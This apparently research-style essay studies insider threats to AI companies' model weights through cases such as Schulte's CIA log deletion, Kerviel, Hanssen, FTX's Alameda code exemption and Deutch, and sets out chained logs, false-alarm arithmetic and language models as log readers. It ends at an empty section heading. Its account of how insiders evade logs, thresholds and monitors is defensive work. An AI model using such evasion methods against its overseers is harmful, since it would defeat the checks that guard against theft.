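Joshua Schulte, a software developer at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), tampered with the stored record. From 2012 to 2016 he worked in a unit that built hacking tools for spying, and for a time he helped administer a server the unit used to develop them.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* reports that in March 2016 Schulte's unit moved him to another branch after a dispute with a colleague. In April he used his administrator powers to give himself back control of a project he had lost. Within weeks the unit noticed, warned him, and ordered that another division take over the developers' administrator privileges. The detective control had worked, but Schulte had secretly opened an administrator session beforehand, which stayed open after the change. On April 20, after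 the other developers had gone home, he used it to restore his privileges, copy the unit's entire archive of tools from the backups, return the network to its earlier state and delete hundreds of log files. He sent the archive to WikiLeaks, which began publishing it in March 2017.

The CIA learned of the theft from WikiLeaks, about a year after it happened. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) estimated that an employee had taken at least 180 gigabytes and perhaps as much as 34 terabytes. The task force wrote that the agency "might still be unaware of the loss" if a hostile state had received the data and kept quiet.

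Deletion partly explained this ignorance, but the task force mainly blamed the lack of any monitoring of what users did on the network and of robust auditing of its servers. As a result, many of the most useful log entries were never created. Users also shared administrator passwords, so even a complete log might have tied an action to an account without showing which of several people had used it.

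The deleted files were still missing at Schulte's trial in 2022. In a transcript available from the Calyx Institute, a lawyer, apparently for the prosecution, explained that an expert witness could describe only what files of that type would record, "because the actual ones are gone". The jury still convicted him. A judge later threw out an obstruction charge but upheld most of the verdict, according to Reuters' *Ex-CIA employee's conviction in big secrets leak is largely upheld* (2023). His 40-year sentence, from February 2024, also covers child pornography, contempt of court and lying to the FBI, so it's a poor guide to the sentence for the theft alone. Prosecutors can evidently convict someone who destroys logs, but by the time they convicted Schulte, WikiLeaks had published documents about 35 of the tools, and prosecutors said the affair had cost the CIA hundreds of millions of dollars.

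The task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the folder containing the finished versions of the tools. That folder was better protected and, at several terabytes, harder to take out. This is mildly encouraging for AI companies, whose model weights are of a similar size, although Schulte may not have tried very hard to get the folder.

Schulte held no senior post. He could erase the record because he had been an administrator of the system that kept it, and a few engineers at any AI company would have the same ability. Senior officials had contributed to the problem much earlier, without bad intent. The network met every requirement the CIA had set for it, but for the sake of speed the agency had let the owners of such systems decide "how or if they will police themselves", in the task force's words, and no single officer had the power to insist on security everywhere.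 An executive who wanted a gap in the record could create one without Schulte's skills, by approving a similar exemption for one urgent project.

### Chained logs

The direct remedy for deletion is to send a copy of every log entry to a machine that the administrator cannot access. Engineers can also make the log tamper-evident, meaning that later changes to it can be detected.

The method uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any piece of text into a short fingerprint called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and a good function makes it practically impossible to find a different text with a matching one. In a chained log, the program calculates the hash of each entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

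h(i) = H(entry(i), h(i−1))

Here H is the hash function and i is the entry's number. Each hash therefore depends on every earlier entry.

Suppose a log has three entries that record how many gigabytes somebody copied: 2, then 40, then 3. A toy hash function, simple enough to check by hand, multiplies each entry by 7, adds 3 times the previous hash, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101. The starting hash, h(0), is 1.

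h(1) = 7 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 17

h(2) = 7 × 40 + 3 × 17 = 331, which leaves a remainder of 28

h(3) = 7 × 3 + 3 × 28 = 105, which leaves a remainder of 4

Now an insider changes the 40 to a harmless-looking 4. The correct hash for the second entry becomes 7 × 4 + 3 × 17 = 79, but the log still contains 28, so anyone who repeats the calculation will see the mismatch. The insider can replace the 28 with 79, but that changes the third hash. The calculation is now 7 × 3 + 3 × 79 = 258, which leaves a remainder of 56, and the log still contains 4.

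| Entry | Original log | Original hash | Altered log | Hash after recalculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 GB | 17 | 2 GB | 17 |
| 2 | 40 GB | 28 | 4 GB | 79 |
| 3 | 3 GB | 4 | 3 GB | 56 |

If the insider also replaces the last hash, the altered log is internally consistent, and nobody can detect the change from the log alone. But someone who kept a copy of the original final hash, 4, where the insider could not reach it will see that it no longer matches. Without that outside copy, the chain only adds some work for a person who can rewrite the whole log.

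The toy function is too weak for real use because entries of 40 and 141 give the same hash. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2^256 possible outputs.

How often the company sends the latest hash outside also matters, because an insider can still rewrite anything added since the last copy. Schulte stole the archive and deleted the logs on the same day. With a daily copy, the CIA could have discovered that older entries were missing, but Schulte might have removed the entries about the theft before the next copy went out. A copy every minute would have given him much less time to do that.

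The outside hash also can't restore what is missing. Someone who knows that the final hash should be 4 can prove that the log has changed, but cannot work out that the second entry used to be 40. The company needs a separate copy of the entries to recover that number. The copy takes up far more space than the hash and contains sensitive information that the company must also protect.

A chain does not prove that the log is complete. If no program records an event, an auditor will find no break in the chain. The bankers' WhatsApp messages would not have broken a chained log, and the scans of Ding's badge would have gone into it as genuine entries. Schemes that sign a model's outputs have a similar gap, because a stolen copy can run without signing anything. Companies can partly address the problem in logs by having each logging program send a "still running" entry every minute, so that switching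 it off leaves visibly missing entries. These entries show that the program was running, but somebody may have set it to ignore the folder that mattered.

Where to keep the outside copy depends on whom the company wants to guard against. An ordinary engineer can't reach a server that the security team controls, but the security chief can. Guarding against the chief executive requires keeping the copy with someone outside the company, such as an auditor. The company could easily send the auditor a hash every few minutes, since a hash reveals practically nothing about the log entries. The auditor still has to obtain the full log to compare with the hash, and may need the chief executive's cooperation to get it.

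## Noticing: alarms, false alarms and unread logs

A complete log is useless until a person or a program picks out the entry that matters. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) describes monitoring data from a company with about 5,500 computer users. Each user generated about 1,000 recorded actions a day, for a daily total of about 5.5 million. At ten seconds per action, a reviewer would need more than 15,000 hours to read one day's records. Companies therefore use software to select which entries people review.

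### How an entry becomes an alarm

The simplest software applies fixed rules, such as raising an alarm whenever someone copies more than 50 gigabytes to a portable drive. Staff can understand a rule like this, and it treats everyone alike unless somebody adds an exception. But an insider who knows the limit can avoid the alarm by copying 49 gigabytes a day over several days. Fixed rules work best for things that almost nobody has a good reason to do.

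Other software compares what people do with what is normal. Senator's team calculated more than 100 measures of each person's day, including the number of emails with attachments and the share of file activity that involved removable drives. They tried comparing each day with the same person's other days, with everyone else's activity that day, and with the activity of similar colleagues. The first comparison worked best on their data.

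An analyst then has to decide whether a flagged event is innocent, and the computer records often don't contain the answer. Senator and colleagues pointed out that the explanation may lie in personnel files, project assignments or working hours. The quickest way to find out is usually to ask the person concerned or their manager, but a good liar can mislead the analyst or the manager.

### Fifty false alarms

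Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, one of whom is stealing. Its detector has an 80% chance of flagging the thief and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The expected number of false alarms is 1% of 4,999, or about 50. The expected number of true alarms is 0.8. The chance that a flagged person is the thief is therefore

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 49.99) = 0.016, or about 1.6%

This is the base-rate problem. When wrongdoers are very rare, even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. An analyst who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right more than 98% of the time, and would probably come to see the detector as a nuisance.

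A company can manage 50 alarms if it runs the check once a year. If it runs the check every day and the errors fall on different people, analysts face about 50 new false alarms each morning. For a flagged person to be as likely guilty as innocent, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one in 6,250 innocent people.

A second check helps a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose the company applies another detector with the same error rates to everyone the first one flagged. The expected number of true alarms falls to 0.64 and of false alarms to 0.5, so a person flagged twice is guilty about 56% of the time. In practice the mistakes are often related. An engineer who moves to an urgent project may work late, open unfamiliar folders and copy large files, all for the same innocent reason.

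Senator's team found the same effect in a company's real records. A "red team", specialists who imitate attackers, added invented cases of insider wrongdoing to the data. These made up 0.08% of user-days, a user-day being one person's activity on one day. On one standard measure the best detector scored 0.979, which means that it would rank a randomly chosen malicious day above a randomly chosen innocent one about 98% of the time. Yet in the best reported result for the 50 most suspicious user-days, only two or three were malicious and the rest were ordinary work. That is about 5%, or 65 times the rate expected by chance, and a patient analyst could check all 50. But the invented cases involved about 0.2% of users, or roughly 11 people, and with a single thief the list would probably have been less accurate.

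### Why rank blurs the picture

Comparing people with their own past behavior works well only if that behavior is regular. For example, a junior engineer might open an average of 20 restricted files a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much the number varies) of 5. A head of research might open an average of 200, with a standard deviation of 150, because the job involves looking into whatever has gone wrong that week. If the software raises an alarm at three standard deviations above the average, the engineer sets it off at 35 files and the head of research at 650. On an average day, stealing an extra 300 files would set off the alarm for the engineer but not for the head of research.

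Comparison with colleagues doesn't solve this, since a company has only one head of research and perhaps a handful of people with similar jobs.

Senior staff's false alarms also take up much of the security team's time. Suppose the 100 most senior staff cause 20 of the 50 false alarms because they travel, work odd hours and have wide access. The security team can cut its workload by 40% by exempting them, or by raising their thresholds until the alarms stop. If none of them has ever stolen anything, a review of past alarms will show that the exemption would not have missed a theft. But it would remove monitoring from the people who could take the most. Someone could propose this without a bad motive, and the senior staff who keep having to explain themselves are unlikely to object.

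If the account of a chief executive with no technical role suddenly opened a folder of model weights, however, a fixed rule could flag it with hardly any risk of a false alarm. The rule would not help if the executive had an engineer do the copying, as in the earlier example of the portable drive.

### Kerviel's 74 alerts

Jérôme Kerviel was a trader at the French bank Société Générale who was allowed to take only small risks. From 2005 he secretly bet on whether markets would rise or fall, and entered invented trades in the opposite direction so that the bets appeared to cancel out. By January 18, 2008 he had built up a bet of €49 billion. The bank discovered it within days and lost €6.4 billion closing it, or €4.9 billion after subtracting the €1.5 billion his bets had made in 2007.

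Jérôme Kerviel's trades at Société Générale set off alerts for a year and a half. *Mission Green* (2008), the report by the bank's internal inspectors, counted 74 email exchanges in which control staff had raised an anomaly in his trading. The inspectors found a direct link to the fraud in 39 of them, an indirect link in 25 and no established link in 10.

Control staff had nearly always followed their procedures. When they asked Kerviel about an anomaly, he explained it and often cancelled or changed the trade so that the problem disappeared. He used forged emails on seven occasions. The procedures didn't tell staff to verify his explanations or inform their superiors, and staff mostly did neither.

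The 25 alerts from the team that monitored market risk are the closest example of the base-rate problem. The team attributed the anomalies to recurring problems with recording trades on the computer systems. This was a sensible guess for a single alert, since recording errors were common and frauds of this kind were not, but a much worse one for the tenth alert about the same trader. The inspectors classified 20 of the 25 alerts as having some link to the fraud.

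Hardly anyone was in a position to notice even ten of the 74 alerts, because they came from 11 kinds of check run by several departments, and Kerviel varied his invented trades so that he dealt less often with the same people. The inspectors also found signs that an assistant who was supposed to provide a first check on his trading had colluded with him. They could not question the assistant because of the criminal investigation, and left the matter to the courts.

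His managers had other clues. His declared earnings rose sixfold in 2007 to €43 million, including €25 million from trading on the bank's own account. The inspectors calculated that his authorised trading could explain only about €3 million of that €25 million. No manager asked for a detailed examination, perhaps partly because people rarely investigate good results.

The alert that finally exposed Kerviel came in January 2008 from accountants calculating how much capital the bank had to hold against its risks. They found eight trades that sharply raised that amount, exchanged emails with him, met him, and kept investigating.

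Kerviel was not a senior insider. Five levels of management separated him from the top of his division's trading business, so he had no authority over the people who raised the alerts and got past them by lying. The inspectors searched for alerts about him after they knew he was guilty, and they did not count similar emails about honest traders, so we can't tell from the figure of 74 how much he stood out at the time.

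### Hanssen's searches

Robert Hanssen, an agent of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), spied for the Soviet Union and then Russia between 1979 and 2001, with long breaks. He became head of a unit at headquarters in 1992, lost that post two years later, and spent most of his remaining career as a liaison officer at the State Department, where nobody supervised him.

Hanssen had a computer connected to the FBI's case system. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003), he often searched the system for his own name and address to find out whether the FBI suspected him. He also searched for the places where he and his Russian contacts left packages for each other. The system could keep an audit trail of such searches, but the FBI reviewed the trails only after an allegation of wrongdoing,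 and nobody had made one against Hanssen. In 1999 he came across the FBI's hunt for a Russian spy. He was the spy they were looking for, but the investigators suspected a CIA officer.

A fixed rule that raised an alarm when agents repeatedly looked themselves up would have suited the Hanssen case. Some innocent agents might look themselves up once out of curiosity, but few would do it regularly, so the alarm would have produced few false positives. The Inspector General thought Hanssen would have struggled to explain his searches if the FBI had used its audit feature.

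Still, Hanssen had explained away suspicious behaviour before. While he was at the State Department, FBI computer specialists found that he had tried to install password-breaking software. They documented it and told the official in charge of security. Hanssen said he had needed the software to connect a colour printer, and he suffered no consequences. Several years earlier he had broken into colleagues' computers and then reported it himself, presenting it as a demonstration of a security flaw, and nobody questioned that explanation either.

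Neither incident went into Hanssen's personnel or security file, so an official who heard one odd explanation could not easily learn about the others. The Justice Department recommended a central store of warning signs about FBI employees. GCN (2007), a publication about government technology, reported that auditors found that more than six years after Hanssen's arrest, the FBI still had not built one.

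Route Fifty's *FBI study* (2002) reported that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, only months after Hanssen's arrest, senior FBI officials lifted many of the restrictions on the case system he had exploited. The restrictions had apparently been slowing investigations.

### What Teixeira's superiors saw

In Jack Teixeira's case, people rather than software noticed the warning signs. Teixeira, a 21-year-old in an intelligence wing of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, leaked highly classified military documents. He later pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 15 years in prison. His superiors had seen him looking at intelligence he did not need for his job, but did not fully report it. According to WBUR's *Air Force disciplines 15 in connection to Teixeira case* (2023), the Air Force's inspector general concluded that several officials had intentionally failed to take required action.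 The Air Force disciplined 15 people, some of whom lost command positions.

Teixeira had no power over these people's careers, yet they did not report everything they had seen. They probably would not have reported more about a general. But none of the three men was an executive, so the effect of rank on noticing is partly an inference. The fraud survey described earlier offers some support for it, since executives' frauds went undiscovered for much longer than employees'.

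### Language models as log readers

Hanssen's searches went unread partly because reading audit trails took people's time. Language models can now do that reading. If each of the 5.5 million daily actions in the company that Senator's team studied took up 30 tokens, a model would have to read 165 million tokens a day. At the 2024 price quoted earlier, half a cent per thousand tokens, this would cost about $825 a day for a company of 5,500 people. Prices have fallen a lot since then.

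Models can also connect log entries that separate checks would treat one by one. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) tested ten language models on 51 days of records from a simulated company. A program tracked what each employee did, and a language model wrote only the messages and other text, so the test had a reliable answer key. The main scores covered two insiders, one disgruntled and one malicious. The malicious one copied files to a folder, compressed them on a later day, and then moved the archive to a cloud drive or a removable disk. He also tricked a colleague over the phone into giving up access to the colleague's account.

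All ten models identified both insiders and connected the three steps of the file theft. Eight of them also wrongly flagged the colleague who had received the phone call. These models linked the call to a suspicious login under his name from an unfamiliar device, but still treated the login as evidence against him. Only Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6 identified him as the victim, because his normal sessions had continued on the same day. An executive who used an innocent engineer's password could cause that engineer to be wrongly flagged in the same way.

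On records from before any wrongdoing began, most of the models wrongly flagged one of 48 innocent employees (2.1%), while Llama 3.3 70B flagged 39 (81.3%). At a rate of 2.1%, a company of 5,000 would have about 100 false alarms, twice as many as in the example above. This estimate is rough, because one error among 48 people is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 0.1% to about 11%. Newer models have also replaced the ones Flynt tested.

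Requiring more evidence before raising an alarm can reduce false alarms, but more insiders may then go undetected. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) reported that a system requiring several kinds of evidence cut false alarms from 79.72 a day to 6.32, which is still about 2,300 a year. Another detector in the same comparison produced only 0.42 a day but found almost none of the insiders. Flynt saw a similar trade-off when a rule requiring two separate warning signs filtered out a third simulated employee, whose only mistake was carelessly putting a password where others could see it. Flynt's remedy was a separate scan for single acts that are serious on their own.

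### How far the test results carry over

The *Hybrid* paper's test data come from a synthetic dataset made by CERT, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, although the paper describes them as real company records. Flynt cites an average F1 score of 0.99 for existing methods on CERT's data. F1 combines the share of insiders found with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The average fell to 0.83 on data from *Chimera* (2025), which used language models to play the employees of three organisations for a month, with 15 types of attack mixed into their ordinary work. *Chimera* is also a simulation, so scores could fall further on a real company's records.

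Test data also tend to contain far more wrongdoing than real life. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) made 1% of the entries in its synthetic system logs malicious. The share in Flynt's data was 3.7%. The table shows how the same imaginary detector, which catches 80% of bad cases and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, performs at different shares of wrongdoing.

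| Setting | Share that is malicious | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the simulated company of Flynt | 3.7% | 75% |
| Entries in the synthetic system logs | 1% | 45% |
| User-days in the data of Senator and colleagues | 0.08% | 6% |
| One thief among 5,000 staff | 0.02% | 1.6% |

The rows count different things, so they can't be used to rank the studies. But the detector is equally good in every row, and only the rate of wrongdoing differs. A company should therefore give more weight to a published false-alarm rate than to an F1 score, and should measure that rate again on its own staff.

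The insiders in Flynt's simulation also worked through computer accounts, and none of the eight simulated behaviours involved a boss giving an order. The results are therefore most relevant to an engineer who steals alone, and have little bearing on an executive who tells an engineer to steal.

Despite the weaknesses of these tests, a program that read all 74 emails about Kerviel would have had a much better chance of detecting a pattern than staff who each saw a few. It could also have checked Hanssen's searches without waiting for an allegation. Anthropic plans to log and analyse all critical development work in roughly this way.

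### Who receives the alarm

Someone still has to choose who receives the program's findings. At Société Générale, the market-risk team reported exceeded limits to Kerviel and his immediate superiors. In October 2007, the team wrote to his desk about a €10 million breach caused by his own trades, and Kerviel replied to confirm it.

Each month the bank also produced a spreadsheet showing how much each group of traders cost it in deposits, and Kerviel's share was plainly too large. The two managers directly above him could have recognised the problem, but the spreadsheet went only to a manager five levels above him, who was too senior to study it. Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008) included among its remedies a review of whether such information reached the right units and level of management.

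An alarm about a trader should probably go to the desk manager. A chief executive has no manager, and an alarm that follows the usual route goes to a security team whose head reports to the chief executive. The company can instead send alarms about its most senior people to a board member or an outside auditor, but it has to set this up before the alarm goes off. It also has to keep the executive from reading the alarm queue, or the executive may use it to check whether anyone is suspicious, as Hanssen did.

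The same applies to the program's settings. Anyone who can raise a threshold or add a name to the exemption list can prevent an alarm, however well the model analyzes the logs. Tips, which exposed more of the frauds in the survey than any other method, don't depend on those settings.

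## Acting on evidence against a superior

An alarm or a tip about an executive still has to lead to an investigation and a penalty. In the worked example, the executive and the clerk differed more at these last two links than at recording and noticing. The numbers in that example were invented, so cases from a bank, a cryptocurrency exchange and the top of the CIA give a better idea of what happens to evidence against powerful people.

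### Why a witness might keep quiet

Suppose an engineer at an AI company learns that somebody there has copied a model for private use. On a simple view, the engineer will report it if

a × b > r × c

where a is the chance that the report leads to action, b is how much the engineer values that action, r is the chance of retaliation, and c is what retaliation would cost. Say that c is 10. If the culprit is a clerk, a might be 0.8 and r might be 0.02, so the engineer reports if b is above 0.25. If the culprit is the chief executive, a might be 0.2 and r might be 0.4, and b has to be above 20. The engineer would need to care 80 times as much about stopping the chief executive.

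Some people would care much more, since a chief executive can do more harm with a model, and some report wrongdoing whatever the consequences for themselves. Extra witnesses also help. If five people know and each has an independent 20% chance of reporting, the chance that at least one reports is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. But colleagues with the same boss have similar reasons to stay silent, and each may assume that someone else has already spoken up.

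An investigator needs permission to seize a suspect's devices, question the suspect and spend money on the case. A manager can grant all of this in an afternoon for a clerk, but when the suspect is the chief executive, almost everyone outside the board who could grant permission or impose a penalty works for the suspect.

### Override as auditors treat it

Outside auditors have a similar problem, because the managers who supply the accounts may have falsified them. The international standard on fraud in audits, ISA 240, therefore tells auditors to presume a risk of management override in every organisation, though the level of risk varies, according to *Management override*, guidance from the British accountancy body ICAEW. Auditors can't rule it out just because the managers seem honest. "Management" here includes board members who take an active part in running the company, since they can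 override a control themselves or tell a manager to do it.

According to a similarly worded standard on TaxGuru, an Indian tax website, auditors are more likely to miss fraud by managers than fraud by employees, partly because managers can often alter the accounting records, directly or through other people.

Because auditors presume the risk, they run certain tests in every audit, even if nothing looks wrong. They examine manual entries in the ledger, check managers' estimates for bias, and ask whether large, unusual transactions had a genuine business purpose. Suppose a finance chief needs another $5 million of profit and tells an accountant to enter it by hand on the last day of the year. The entry has the right approval and sets off no alarm, but auditors look for entries like it. The revised version of the standard, the IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)*, applies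 to financial periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026.

An AI company could borrow the method by having an outside reviewer list every exception to the rules on copying weights and ask what each one was for, without waiting for an alarm. This would at least uncover cases like the earlier example of the model on a portable drive.

COSO, an American group that publishes guidance on internal controls, sponsored *Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, a study of alleged accounting fraud at US public companies. It covered 347 cases that the SEC had investigated between 1998 and 2007, according to IAS Plus' *Study of 347 accounting frauds in the United States* (2010). The SEC named the chief executive, the finance chief or both in 89% of the cases, according to Going Concern's *COSO Study Finds Accounting Frauds Getting Larger*. The median fraud was $12.1 million, but more than 30 of the frauds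 involved $500 million or more.

The COSO study's 89% figure covers only false financial statements, which top executives are unusually well placed to produce, and being named by the SEC is only an accusation. The ACFE survey, which covered every kind of workplace fraud, attributed 16% of cases to owners and executives. The COSO figure still suggests that when the offence is misstating a company's results, a control run by the finance chief's own staff will often depend on people who work for a suspect.

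Within two years of the end of the SEC's investigation, prosecutors had indicted about 20% of the chief executives and finance chiefs. Courts convicted more than 60% of those indicted, according to *The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO) recently issued* (2010), a summary of the study. Roughly one in eight of the executives was therefore convicted. The SEC can also seek fines and bans without a criminal case, so the others may still have been punished.

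The professors compared the fraud companies with similar ones that had no known fraud, and found few differences between their boards. But the fraud companies replaced their auditors more often. Between their last honest accounts and their last false ones, 26% did so, compared with 12% of the others over the same period. Some companies may have wanted to get rid of an auditor who asked awkward questions, but some auditors may have left because they disliked what they saw. Most of the frauds took place before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on auditors and executives, so the pattern may be weaker today.

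### An audit warning at Barings

Nick Leeson ran the Singapore futures office of Barings, a British bank. He traded and also supervised the staff who settled and recorded the trades. He was not especially senior in the bank, but the people whose records could have exposed him reported to him.

In August 1994 the bank's internal auditors called for Leeson to immediately stop supervising the accounting, according to internal documents reported by The Independent. This separation of duties required no proof of wrongdoing, and a manager in London could have ordered it. High-level meetings from October 1994 onwards produced no action, and Leeson avoided meetings with executives who wanted explanations. He also shredded documents, lied to the outside auditors and falsified reports to the Singapore exchange.

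Barings' London office meanwhile sent its Singapore office a total of £760 million without ever fully checking that the money matched the trades of the bank and its clients. A government statement in Hansard (1995), the record of the British Parliament, summarised the official inquiry, the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995). The inquiry thought that more thorough tests by the outside auditors in London would probably have shown how poorly supported the requests for money were.

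The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) notes that Leeson's unauthorised trading lasted more than two years. The losses were still only about £208 million at the end of 1994, but they grew to £827 million by the time the bank collapsed in late February 1995. If Barings had carried out the auditors' recommendation within four months, it might have avoided about three-quarters of the loss.

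The reason it did not is less clear. Leeson's office appeared to be very profitable, which probably made the change seem less urgent, and the audit had not accused him of anything. A Singapore court later sentenced him to six and a half years in prison, of which he served four, according to Human Factors 101's *Barings Bank*. By the time he was sentenced, Barings was no longer an independent bank.

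### An exemption in FTX's code

Sam Bankman-Fried controlled both FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and Alameda Research, a trading firm that was one of its customers. FTX let customers borrow to trade, and its software automatically sold their holdings if their losses grew too large for their collateral. Bankman-Fried advertised this preventive control as a strength of the exchange.

In mid-2020 Bankman-Fried directed subordinates to change the software so that Alameda's balance, unlike any other customer's, could fall below zero, according to an SEC complaint quoted in Cyprus Mail's *How a secret software change allowed FTX to use client money* (2022). He told investors that Alameda got no special treatment. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2023), which a US markets regulator filed against FTX's engineering chief, Nishad Singh,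 alleges that Singh and others also exempted Alameda from the automatic sales. Together the changes gave Alameda almost unlimited credit and access to more than $8 billion of customers' assets. Singh, who reported directly to Bankman-Fried, pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2023.

The exemption had to leave a record because it was written in code that other engineers could read. In May 2022, staff at LedgerX, an American company that FTX owned, were checking whether they could use the code of FTX's offshore exchange in the United States. One of them, Jim Outen, wrote to his boss, chief risk officer Julie Schoening, that in several places "Alameda gets special treatment in one way or another". She replied that the offshore exchange had looser rules but that they should clean up this sort of thing, according to Fox Business' *FTX employees found Alameda’s secret backdoor months before collapse*.

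The American Bankruptcy Institute's *FTX Employees Found Alameda’s Secret Backdoor Months Before Collapse* reports that the team told the head of their division, who discussed it with one of Bankman-Fried's lieutenants. Nobody fixed the code. The company fired Schoening that summer, and PYMNTS's *FTX Workers Knew of Alameda ‘Backdoor’ Long Before Collapse* reports conflicting accounts of why. Even if her dismissal was unrelated to the warning, each step up the normal reporting line had brought the warning closer to the man who had ordered the exemption.

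FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, about six months after Outen's message. Within six weeks, two of Bankman-Fried's closest colleagues, FTX co-founder Gary Wang and former Alameda head Caroline Ellison, had pleaded guilty. The code featured prominently in the prosecution's case. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, as ABA Journal's *Fenwick & West 'closely intersected' with FTX's improper operations and management* reports, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

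The record was excellent, and the penalty was among the heaviest given for fraud. Prosecutors could use the code because Bankman-Fried had lost control of the company in bankruptcy and his colleagues had reason to cooperate. The same code had been available for more than two years while he was in charge, but that had not stopped a single withdrawal.

### The CIA director's computers

John Deutch directed the CIA from May 1995 to December 1996. Three days after he left, a security officer went to his house to check a government computer that he wanted to keep. The computer was connected to the internet and meant only for unclassified work, but the officer found what looked like classified files on it. Technicians later recovered 42 complete classified documents and 32 fragments, some of them Top Secret, from Deutch's computers and memory cards.

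The agency would normally have confiscated the equipment at once, but the official whom the officer phoned told him to wait. The official took the matter to the executive director, Nora Slatkin, and the general counsel, Michael O'Neil, both Deutch appointees. O'Neil told Deutch about the discovery. Deutch kept four memory cards for another six days and the hard drive for ten. On or around December 20, someone had erased 1,083 items from one card and reformatted another. Deutch later said that he had gone through the cards to delete personal information.

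O'Neil kept the cards in his safe until February 3, 1997. A senior administrator recalled asking him for them three or four times, but O'Neil denied refusing to hand them over. The head of the security inquiry drafted questions for Deutch but never got to ask them. In August one of the agency's legal advisers complained that the investigation had been "one in name only".

The CIA's second most senior lawyer decided that the agency did not need to report a possible crime to the Justice Department. She reasoned in part that the director issued the rules on classified material and could therefore waive them for himself. The legal adviser disagreed, partly because some of the material belonged to a programme that the CIA did not control. A company's lawyers could make her argument for a chief executive who has the final say over its security policy. If the executive may grant exceptions, copying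 the weights might not count as a violation.

The CIA dealt with a very similar case in the same months. A senior official, well below the director in rank, had also written classified documents on computers he used to visit the internet.

| | Senior official | Former director |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | November 1996 | December 17, 1996 |
| Report to the Justice Department | December 13, 1996 | March 19, 1998 |
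| CIA tells Congress | September 1997 | June 1998 |
| Penalty from the CIA | Demotion by one grade, 30 working days without pay and a two-year reprimand (June 1997) | Suspension of security clearances (August 1999) |

Unlike the other official, Deutch had a safe at home and permission to take classified papers there. He had also left the agency, so it could no longer demote him or stop his pay. But neither difference explains why nobody interviewed him, or why the report to the Justice Department took 15 months.

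Because of that delay, the case missed the deadline for an independent prosecutor. The law at the time provided for one in cases against CIA directors, but only until a year after they left office. The Justice Department received the report three months after that period ended, and in April 1999 it declined to prosecute.

In August the CIA (1999) announced that George Tenet, Deutch's successor, had suspended Deutch's clearances indefinitely, and that the agency's inspector general had found no evidence that national security information was lost. The Los Angeles Times (2000) reported that the inspector general also faulted O'Neil and Slatkin, though Slatkin denied interfering and Deutch said he had never tried to influence the outcome. The CIA later disciplined six current and former officials for mishandling the inquiry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Reprimands 6 for Actions in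 Deutch Investigation*. The Justice Department reopened the case, and in January 2001 Deutch agreed to plead guilty to a misdemeanour. President Clinton, on his last day in office, pardoned Deutch before prosecutors filed the charge.

Deutch no longer had authority over anyone at the CIA when the inquiry began. But people who owed him their jobs ran the inquiry, and their concern for his privacy was enough to slow it, whether or not anyone meant to protect him from punishment.

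### Petraeus and the eight notebooks

David Petraeus, a later CIA director, had less influence over his investigators because they worked for the FBI. They came across his case by chance in 2012, while investigating harassing emails that his biographer, Paula Broadwell, had sent to another woman. Petraeus admitted to an affair with Broadwell but denied giving her classified information. When he asked the FBI's deputy director whether they could settle the matter quietly, the bureau made clear that its agents would follow the facts. He resigned two weeks after his interview.

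Petraeus had given Broadwell eight notebooks containing code words for secret programmes and the identities of covert officers. She had recorded him telling her that they held classified material, which gave investigators unusually strong evidence. These details come from an account carried by Jewish World Review, for which six current and former officials described the negotiations.

The FBI and federal prosecutors recommended felony charges, as PBS's *Federal prosecutors recommend felony charges against David Petraeus* (2015) reported. After months of negotiation, the government accepted a guilty plea to one misdemeanour, with a recommended fine of $40,000. The judge raised the fine to $100,000 and imposed two years' probation, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of North Carolina's *Judgment in a Criminal Case* (2015).

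Prosecutors never charged Petraeus with lying to the FBI, although he admitted in the plea agreement that his statements had been false. The Intercept's *Petraeus plea deal reveals two tier justice system leaks* (2015) points out that other people have gone to prison for that offence.

Petraeus's lawyers argued that he had not intended to disclose secrets to the public, that Broadwell's book contained none, and that cabinet members had published classified material in their memoirs without being prosecuted. The attorney general, Eric Holder, said that a felony conviction would have been very hard to obtain. Some officials also wanted to avoid a trial involving both an affair and government secrets. Rank can help a defendant in such a case even if nobody does him a favour, because a senior official can afford excellent lawyers and knows more secrets that a trial might expose.

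Stephen Kim, a State Department contractor, was sent to prison for 13 months for telling a Fox News reporter about a secret report on North Korea. WHYY's *David Petraeus is more equal than others* reports that when Petraeus made his deal, Kim's lawyer protested to Holder about a "profound double standard". The two cases differ substantially in harm, and arguably in intent, because Kim gave his information to a reporter, who published it, whereas the notebooks' secrets did not appear in Broadwell's book. But the notebooks covered far more than one report, and the Justice Department said that their disclosure could have caused "exceptionally grave damage". Rank probably explains some of the gap between the sentences, but two cases are too few to tell how much.

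Petraeus did lose his post, and probably any chance of becoming president. For someone with so much to lose, that may have been a heavier penalty than the fine. He lost the post quickly because the people with the evidence didn't depend on him for their jobs.

### Channels outside the chain of command

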